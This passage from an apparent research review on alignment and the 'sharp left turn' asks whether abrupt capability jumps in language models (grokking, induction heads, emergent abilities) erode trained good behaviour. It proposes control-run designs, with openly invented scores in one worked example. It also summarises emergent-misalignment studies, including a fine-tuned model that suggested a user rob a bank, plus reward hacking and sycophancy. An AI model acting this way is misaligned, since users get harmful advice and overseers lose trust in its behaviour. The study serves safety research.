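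Training through the drop takes 30,000 steps of 256 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. (The paper lists about 13 million tokens for 100,000 steps, but these settings give 13 billion.) Training BERT's 110 million parameters on 4 billion tokens takes roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, somewhat fewer than one of Olsson and colleagues' small models needs. Sixty runs would take a single GPU between several days and two weeks. Public checkpoints exist for five similar BERT models, but they are too far apart to show when the attention spike occurs.

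The gain is broad for such a small model. Accuracy clearly improved on most of the BLiMP tests and, after a little further training, on most tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. A few BLiMP tests got worse when the attention pattern formed, so even a broad gain can disrupt something that worked before. The gain is also sudden, taking 10,000 steps, or 1% of the million that the researchers planned. But it comes early in training, and a model that only fills gaps cannot refuse a request, so a test of refusal would need a proxy, something like a masked position that the model must fill with a refusal word whenever a marker appears.

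### Grammar that generalizes late

Measuring grokking requires a split between training and held-out examples. Language-model pretraining has no such split for any particular skill, because the model learns every skill, including grammar, from the same stream of text. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a split from text the model has seen.

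The researchers reduce each BLiMP pair to the shortest phrases that contain the error and the words needed to recognize it. For example, "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches" become "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counts as exposed if either phrase appears word for word in the run's training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The researchers then record the training step at which accuracy first reaches 80% on each group, and the difference between the two steps is the delay in generalization.

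They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. For the 60-million-parameter model, which they trained with three seeds, exposed pairs reached 80% before unexposed pairs in five of six tests, with delays of 100 to 900 steps. The longest delay was in a test of subject–verb agreement, where one seed never reached 80% on unexposed pairs.

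Muckatira and colleagues also divided the pairs at random 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes, which rarely produced delays as long as those observed. In each of the five tests, the observed delay was statistically significant in at least two seeds. Their main analysis drops the sixth test, which had no delay, so the finding that all five remaining tests show a delay is partly a result of selection. They had also selected the six from BLiMP's 67 tests because the models learned them within 2,000 steps, but not immediately.

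Exposure may not be the cause of the delay. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to consist of common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. The random divisions control for group size but not for word frequency. In addition, a phrase counts as exposed even if it first occurs near the end of the run, long after accuracy has reached 80%. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases with equally common words would help separate the effect of exposure from that of word frequency.

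The resemblance to grokking is also loose, because both groups improve together, with one only somewhat behind. The improvement is not very abrupt either. In one agreement test, it took up a fifth of the run. Accuracy was 51% at step 200 and then 57%, 64%, 70% and 82% at the next four checkpoints, while the average difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences rose from −0.26 to 1.89.

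Among the possible hosts that need little compute, this set-up is the most realistic. The models learn to predict the next token from natural text and see little of it more than once. A run of the 60-million-parameter model takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so sixty runs would take a few days at most on one GPU. Experimenters can use the smallest model, which reached 80% on unexposed pairs earlier than the largest in most tests. The researchers suggest that limited capacity forces a small model to find general patterns sooner.

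The study's evidence is weakest on the mechanism. As accuracy rose, a few heads began to attend from the critical word to the word that determines its form. One head's average attention from nouns such as "sketch" to "this" grew by about 0.8. But the researchers did not remove these heads or prevent them from forming, so the evidence is only correlational. They also did not test a control run.

The gain is also narrow, because the model learns each rule at a different time. The study is useful for an alignment experiment because its split separates phrases that the model handles early from those it handles only later. Suppose the proxy is to give a refusal token whenever a verb disagrees with its subject. The experimenter could train the model to do this on exposed phrases, then test whether the behavior extends to unexposed ones as soon as the model gets their grammar right.

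### Breakthroughs under a smooth loss

A language model can gain abilities suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model learns one skill every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, and each skill lowers the average loss by 0.01 almost at once. The loss curve for the whole run would look like a straight line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such events by breaking the loss down in two ways. They follow it separately for each token, and they divide each change in loss among different directions in which the weights can move. For a direction *b*, its share of the change between two checkpoints is approximately

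(*b* · *g*)(*b* · Δθ)

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on that token and Δθ is the change in the weights. A correction for curvature improves the estimate. The researchers use the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, then group the tokens whose losses change at the same time along one direction. They call the method POLCA.

One test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer that adds three-digit numbers. The model learns the digits of the answer at different times, so grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separates the digits, but it does not separate the tokens that require carrying a 1. In the best group from ordinary loss curves, 51% of tokens needed a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. About 36% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, compared with none of the groups from ordinary loss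 curves.

In a 40-million-parameter model, the method found groups of cases in Wikipedia text that share a grammatical role. In one group, "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Movement along a single direction helped the model with phrases that rename a noun, such as "Paris, the capital", and slightly hurt it on similar-looking items in lists.

These breakthroughs may not be sudden gains in ability. The total loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth, because movement in other directions also affected it. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also excluded the roughly half of tokens on which movement in that direction raised the loss. They worked only with small models and needed frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps in the addition task. Even so, a smooth loss curve in a control run is weak evidence that nothing abrupt happened.

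### Jumps between model sizes

Much of the public discussion of sudden abilities concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's plots, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. In the LaMDA family, a similar jump in arithmetic came at 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 abilities on Wei, Tay and colleagues' full list.

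Some of these abilities are closely related to alignment. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and those with about 100 billion better, though other researchers soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design. On one truthfulness benchmark, only the largest model in the Gopher family, with 280 billion parameters, scored above chance. Good behaviour itself could therefore emerge with scale, whereas in the sharp left turn scenario capability grows and alignment does not.

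How abrupt such a jump looks depends partly on which model sizes exist. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, PaLM models rose above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters. There is no PaLM model between those sizes, so the rise could have been gradual.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raises the more general objection that many apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, while the average number of correct tokens rises evenly from 5 to 7 to 9.

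If the objection is right, a harsh enough metric should create a jump where nobody had seen one. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that Schaeffer produced this effect in a vision model.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of the objection. For six of their tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers improved at sizes where accuracy was still near chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit could not be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where an answer has no parts. The lack of partial credit also does not explain why the intermediate steps of a longer solution become better than chance.

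Accuracy on multiple-choice questions still has a threshold, since a small shift in probabilities can change which option is most probable. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore replaces accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It applies them to exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval). Both measures, like accuracy, began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value.

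This result counters the claim that the metric alone creates the jump, at least for those tests. It does not show that the ability arrives quickly, because loss falls slowly late in training, and a gain that looks steep when plotted against loss may be spread over a long stretch of the run.

The syntax transition in BERT is better evidence because Chen and colleagues used continuous measures within a single run. They replaced accuracy on BLiMP with the correct sentence's share of the pair's total probability, and the count of correct attention targets with the amount of attention those targets received. Both breaks remained with these measures, and also when the researchers measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by training steps.

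According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some discontinuities may be genuine and encourage researchers to look inside the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that they object to calling an ability unpredictable when another metric would have made it predictable, but do not reject harsh metrics as such. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

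A jump in a harsh metric can matter for a study of the sharp left turn even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly. For someone who needs a ten-step task done without error, a model that succeeds 35% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 3% of the time. But such a jump differs from the formation of an induction circuit, where the network starts to solve the problem in a new way. Researchers can use a small model that forms a new circuit to test the effect of internal reorganization, but it is a poor stand-in for a large model whose reliability rises evenly until long tasks become feasible.

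### Released models in 2026

The progress of released models looks steady when averaged over many tests but can look sudden on individual ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best scores, all from OpenAI models, were 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch finds that growth accelerated in 2024 and has since been about 14 or 15 points a year. Between the last two scores, it was about 16 points a year.

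Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation published the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, according to a revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation later reported scores of about 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). At its recent rate, the Epoch index gains seven or eight points in that time, less than a fifth of its rise since GPT-4.

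FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took a little longer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports a best score of about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

The index can rise steadily while individual benchmarks jump, for the same reason that a smooth loss curve can contain many breakthroughs. Each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, and scores climb quickly while models pass through that range. Because benchmarks climb at different times, their average rises more steadily. People who design new benchmarks add to the effect by looking for tasks that current models fail.

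A jump between releases may not come from a change in the model's weights. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% comes from a standard harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and returns its moves. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, a difference of 37 points without any training. Even when the weights do change, comparing two releases doesn't show when in training the gain occurred. Developers could look for an abrupt change in their own checkpoints, but outsiders usually see only the finished models.

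### Breadth, new tasks and prior ability

The small transitions resemble these real gains in different respects:

| Transition | Breadth | Use on new tasks | Ability beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking on modular addition | One operation | None, only new pairs of numbers | Answers its training examples |
| Induction heads in language models | Any text with repetition | Copies unfamiliar sequences | Mostly token frequencies and short phrases |
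| In-context learning on labelled characters | One format | New characters or new labels | Little beyond choosing a label from the context |
| A general rule for regression, Markov chains or modular functions | One family of problems | New tasks of the same form | Usually little |
| Syntax in BERT | Most grammar tests and many others | New sentences | Simple word associations |
| Delayed grammar | One rule at a time | New phrases | Some common phrases |

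Syntax in BERT and induction heads are the most like real capability gains in breadth, because each affects a large part of ordinary text. The artificial tasks are closer in novelty, because a network that has learned a general rule for modular functions can work out a function that was not in its training data, whereas BERT only handles new sentences in a familiar language. None of the small networks adapts to a different kind of problem, as a model must do on ARC-AGI-3.

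The small networks all change while they can still do very little, whereas the sharp left turn and the gains in released models both start from a system that is already useful. Even on the long plateau before grokking, the network's only skill is recalling memorized sums. The swings that Wen and colleagues observed in OLMo 3 occur in a capable model, but they are not lasting gains, and tracking them requires checkpoints from a training run that few researchers could afford to repeat.

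## Designing the before-and-after measurement

Suppose a network follows a trained rule almost perfectly just before a host transition and breaks it in a third of cases afterwards. The transition may be the cause, but so may the many training steps between the two checkpoints. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless further training can weaken good behavior even when the model gains no new ability. The experimenter therefore needs to estimate how often the network would have broken the rule by the second checkpoint without the transition.

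### Subtracting the effect of further training

Economists face the same problem when they judge the effect of a new law, and they often solve it with a method called difference-in-differences. Let *M*₀ and *M*₁ be the alignment proxy's scores in the main run before and after the transition, and let *C*₀ and *C*₁ be its scores in the control run at the same training steps. The estimated effect of the transition is

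*E* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

The second bracket is the change that happens without the transition. If the score falls by 0.1 in both runs, *E* is 0, and further training explains the whole fall.

The formula assumes that without the transition the main run would have changed as much as the control run did. Nobody can observe this directly, but the experimenter can apply the formula to two checkpoints from before the transition, where the result should be close to 0. If it isn't, the runs were already drifting apart, and *E* would include that drift as well as the effect of the transition.

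The assumption is easier to meet if both runs start from the same checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this a forked-run experiment, in which researchers continue training from one checkpoint in several ways and vary a single factor. *M*₀ and *C*₀ are then equal, so *E* is *M*₁ − *C*₁. Chance can still make the continuations diverge. The review describes how Frankle and colleagues restarted training from the same checkpoint with different random noise. Restarts from late checkpoints tended to reach closely related solutions, but restarts from early ones could reach quite different solutions. Many host transitions come early, so an experimenter should run several continuations of each kind.

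A control run can also postpone the transition instead of preventing it. If the transition and the proxy's fall both come 300,000 sequences later in the control run, the amount of training is unlikely to explain the fall. Olsson and colleagues used this logic when they changed their models' architecture and found that induction heads and in-context learning shifted together. They also checked that no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with their phase change. An alignment experiment needs the same check, because such a change could affect the proxy by itself.

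### Control runs for each host

Researchers already know how to prevent, delay or reverse most of the host transitions, but every known intervention also changes something else:

| Host transition | Control run | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking on modular addition | No weight decay | All weights can grow larger, including those behind the proxy |
| Induction heads in language models | One layer instead of two | The control has fewer weights and lacks every mechanism that needs two layers |
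| Induction heads in one-layer models with smeared keys | One layer with ordinary keys | Heads in the main run can use the preceding token for other purposes too |
| Induction heads on labelled characters | Clamped attention | The clamped part stops learning |
| Fading of in-context learning | L2 regularization | All weights shrink |
| Fading of in-context learning | Identical drawings in context and query | The task becomes easier |
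| Return from a general rule to memorized tasks | More training tasks | The network sees each task less often |
| Syntax in BERT | Penalty on syntactic attention | The network learns a different strategy |

Comparing a model with smeared keys to an ordinary model is better than comparing a one-layer model to a two-layer model, because both models can have the same depth and the smeared-key model has only one extra parameter per head. In deeper models, the ordinary model is a control only until it forms its own induction heads.

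L2 regularization, identical drawings and a larger number of tasks all preserve a general solution after it has appeared, so they control for its later loss but cannot show how its arrival affected the proxy. The better control for the arrival of in-context learning is the run in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token.

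Researchers have already used runs without a transition as controls for internal measurements of grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) measured how much more closely updates to a network's final readout fit the training examples than the test examples. This gap was large before grokking and much smaller in matched networks that did not grok. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) computed a number from the gradients that falls from above 1 to below 1 at grokking and stays above 1 in networks that never grok. Neither paper tracked a trained behaviour such as refusal.

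The gradient study also offers a convenient way to line up runs that make the transition at different times. If a run groks at epoch *g* (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the relative time of any other epoch is

*t* = (epoch − *g*) / *g*

The transition is then always at *t* = 0, and *t* = −0.5 is halfway to it. This matters because *g* ranged from 29 to 3,000 across the networks in that study. A control run has no *g*, so the experimenter can use the value from the main run with the same seed.

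An extra pair of runs can measure the side effect of an intervention. For grokking, the experimenter could train two networks on the proxy alone, one with weight decay and one without. Suppose the proxy's score falls by 0.05 more without weight decay. The control run's score is then probably about 0.05 too low, so *E* understates any harm from the transition by that amount. The correction is approximate, because the side effect may differ in a network that also learns to add.

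### A worked design on labelled characters

The following design is an illustration. Nobody has reported running it, and all its scores are invented.

The experiment uses the two-layer network and few-shot task of Singh and colleagues, in which the network has to give the label of the context character that matches the query. There are 50 characters and five labels, 0 to 4. The experimenter adds a sixth output, "blank", and a rule that the network must always answer "blank" instead of label 3. The experimenter teaches the rule with 40 of the characters and tests it with the other ten.

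**Reaching the plateau.** The experimenter first trains the network on the ordinary task, with the second layer's attention clamped so that every head divides it equally between the two labels in the context. The network can't match the query to its label, so it stays on the plateau and gives each of the two labels a probability of about 0.5. This includes label 3 when it is in the context, so the network can break the rule before the transition as well as after it. If it could not yet output label 3, a perfect score at this point would be meaningless.

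Singh and colleagues used clamping to supply finished parts of the induction circuit, but their code should also be able to withhold a part. The experimenter still has to confirm that accuracy stays near 50%, because the network might learn the task despite the clamp.

**Teaching the rule.** With the clamp still on, the correct answer becomes "blank" whenever the query is a teaching character with label 3. When the query is a test character, the context never contains label 3, so the network sees neither an example of the rule nor an exception to it for these characters. On the plateau, the network can follow the rule by treating a 3 in the context as "blank". If the context contains labels 3 and 1, the network would give about half its probability to "blank" and half to 1.

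Once the rule is stable, the experimenter saves a checkpoint and continues training from it in two runs. The experimenter removes the clamp in the main run, so the induction circuit can form, and keeps it on in the control run. Both runs get the same sequences in the same order, and none of these sequences include label 3, so training neither repeats nor contradicts the rule. The experimenter should also test the main run after removing the clamp but before any further training, because the sudden change in attention could shift the score by itself.

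Every test sequence has a test character as its query and label 3 somewhere in its context. In half of the sequences, label 3 matches the query. The obedience score is 1 minus the average probability the network assigns to label 3.

This balance between matching and non-matching queries keeps the scale the same before and after the transition. A network that never learned the rule scores about 0.5 on the plateau, because it gives label 3 half of its probability every time. It also scores about 0.5 after the transition, when it gives label 3 almost all of its probability in half of the sequences and almost none in the rest. If 3 matched the query in every test sequence, the same network's score would fall from 0.5 to nearly 0 just because it learned the task.

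The invented scores are:

| Run | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, with the transition | 0.98 | 0.71 | −0.27 |
| Control run, without it | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

The estimated effect is

*E* = (0.71 − 0.98) − (0.95 − 0.98) = −0.24

A network without the rule scores 0.5, so this is almost half of the possible fall. A score of 0.71 means the network gives label 3 an average probability of 0.29. If nearly all of that probability comes from the sequences in which 3 matches the query, the network breaks the rule in about 58% of them.

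The experimenter would then compute the score for the 40 teaching characters. If obedience stays near 0.98 for them, the network kept the rule for the characters it learned it on but failed to extend it to others, which is the shallow alignment that Soares describes. If obedience falls as far for them as for the other characters, the transition damaged the rule itself.

A real experiment might well find no effect. The network's copying step treats a label the same way whichever character it belongs to, so a network that has learned to turn 3 into "blank" on the plateau may keep doing so. That result would mean little unless the test could detect a failure. The experimenter can check this by adding a run in which a few training sequences reward the answer 3 and seeing whether the score drops.

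### Other explanations for the scores

A network can look obedient because it is unable to do the forbidden thing. In the worked design, label 3 is absent from both runs after the fork, so the new induction heads might fail to find it. Singh and colleagues measure a head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. When 3 is the correct label and the network answers "blank", the answer is evidence of obedience only if this number is high, which shows that the network found the label and withheld it. A network that answers "blank" to everything would also get a perfect score, so the experimenter has to record accuracy on the other labels too.

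The same problem occurs in language models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for bad advice. As training continued, the models became more misaligned but also less coherent. They therefore used the latest checkpoint that had less than 5% incoherent answers and met a looser limit of 15% on a broader measure. This keeps garbled text from distorting the comparison, though it may mean comparing runs of different lengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related distinction in models trained on human feedback. In reward hacking, the reward rises while the quality for users falls, and in a collapse both fall, so distinguishing the two requires measuring reward and quality separately.

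Forgetting is harder to remove from *E*. The control run accounts for the forgetting that comes with further training (0.03 in the example), but the weights may change faster during the transition, which may erase more of a rule that no example reinforces. *E* would then include this extra forgetting. That is correct if the aim is to find out whether the transition harms the rule, but misleading if the aim is to find out whether the new ability overrides it. Another pair of runs can help if the teaching characters continue to supply examples of the rule after the fork. If the model in these runs still obeys the rule on the test characters after the transition, occasional reminders are enough to prevent the failure.

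Scores near the top of a scale can hide changes. An obedience score of 0.98 has almost no room to rise, and a rule can weaken considerably inside the network before the score moves. One remedy is to convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the example, the main run goes from 3.89 to 0.90 and the control run from 3.89 to 2.94, so the effect is about −2.05. The control run's fall is a ninth of the main run's on the original scale but almost a third in log-odds. Because the choice of scale determines which changes count as equal, the experimenter should choose one before training starts and treat a result that holds on only one scale as weak.

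Results can depend heavily on the random seed. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on the same preference data, with five seeds each. At one setting, the variance of a sycophancy score across seeds was 0.783 for Mistral-7B and 0.0003 for LLaMA-2-7B. Two experimenters who each ran Mistral once could have reported very different scores.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much *E* varies between them. If the standard deviation of *E* is 0.15, ten pairs of runs give a standard error of 0.15/√10, or about 0.047, which is small enough to show an effect of −0.24 clearly. An effect of −0.05 would need 36 pairs to reach twice its standard error. At seven minutes per run, the 72 runs would take a little over eight hours. The experimenter should also publish *E* for every pair, because an average of −0.24 could come from a moderate failure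 in every network or a complete failure in half of them.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make unrelated changes appear simultaneous, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge for their large models. In the character task, the main drop in the loss takes about 200,000 sequences, so a checkpoint every 10,000 sequences gives about 20 measurements during the drop and 100 in a run of a million sequences. If obedience starts to fall before induction strength rises, the new circuit is probably not the cause.

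For most hosts, researchers can find a safe "before" checkpoint only after the run, when they know what the finished mechanism looks like. The forked design avoids this problem because the second layer cannot start to learn matching until the experimenter removes the clamp.

### Abrupt misalignment in fine-tuned models

No published experiment seems to have followed an alignment proxy through any of these host transitions and compared it with a control run, though unpublished projects or blog posts may exist. Wen and colleagues came close with their two OLMo 3 checkpoints, but without a control run they couldn't show why the robustness differed.

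Other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect by training on incorrect advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

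As a control, they trained other copies of the model on correct answers to requests from the same field, with three seeds for every data set. These copies did not become misaligned, so the content of the answers can explain the effect but fine-tuning in general cannot.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter and found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the original model stays fixed. At rank 1, the smallest possible size, each adapter matrix is a single vector. Turner and colleagues linked the transition to a sudden turn in the path of the adapter's weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) described this method in *An Emergent Mirage* and tried to repeat the result.

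To detect such a turn at step *t*, Rao and colleagues compare the adapter vector with its values five steps earlier and five steps later. They compute the cosine similarity between

*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses completely.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, and the adapter's path turned sharply near step 200, but they saw no link between this turn and the rate of misaligned answers. Later phases had many such turns, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. One weakness of the comparison is that the turn appears in a run with one small adapter, while the misalignment rates they cite come from a run with larger ones, according to the caption. Even so, an experimenter should not use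 the weights alone to decide when behaviour changed.

Their other finding is a warning about control data. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even after the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. The lasting realignment had come largely from the difference in length.

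### Why this tests a different claim

The sharp left turn begins with a gain in ability, but in these fine-tuning experiments the model gains no major new ability, and the training data contain the bad behaviour. A sudden rise in misalignment shows that a model's behaviour can change quickly when training rewards bad behaviour. It doesn't show what happens to good behaviour when training still rewards it, or no longer covers it, while the model gains a new ability.

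The failures are also opposites, since emergent misalignment is a narrow lesson that spreads too far, for example from car maintenance to bank robbery, while Soares expects good behaviour to spread too little. Wang and colleagues also found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. If anything, this suggests that good behaviour can spread easily too, although Rao and colleagues' experience with answer lengths is a reason for caution.

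*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured the narrow skill and the broad misalignment separately. As the rank of the adapter rose from 1 to 64, models trained on insecure code wrote insecure code more often, while their general misalignment fell almost to zero. Because this compares separately trained models, it can't show when either behavior emerges during training, but it shows that misalignment need not grow with the skill that training teaches. The result also limits what rank-1 adapter experiments can show about ordinary training, which changes all the weights.

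### Order effects in preference training

Pollanen's experiments test whether a temporary phase of training leaves lasting damage. They use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable. Pollanen treats a higher value of DPO's β setting as stronger pressure toward the preferred answers, although in the usual derivation a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The comparison below doesn't depend on which interpretation is right.

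Pollanen trained Mistral-7B along two paths that ended at the same setting, with five seeds for each:

| | Path A | Path B | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 200 steps at β = 0.01 | 200 steps at β = 0.02, then 200 at β = 0.01 | |
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The scores compare the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, and a positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to the right one. All three scores were lower on path B. Pollanen concludes that exposure to the higher β caused losses that persisted after β came down.

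The statistical evidence is modest. The change in resistance to false claims, the measure closest to alignment, was not significant and was measured with only two test questions. Neither of the other two results would remain significant at the 5% level after the simplest correction for three tests. For logic, Pollanen also reports a rank-based test with *p* = 0.0625, the lowest value possible for that test with five pairs.

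The design also leaves it unclear why Path B produced a worse result. Path B had twice as many training steps, and Pollanen finds it striking that the model did worse despite them, but the extra steps may have caused the decline. The study lacks a control run of 400 steps at β = 0.01. If that run's logic score also fell to about −0.12, the length of training would explain the result. If it stayed near +0.29, the higher β would be the likely cause.
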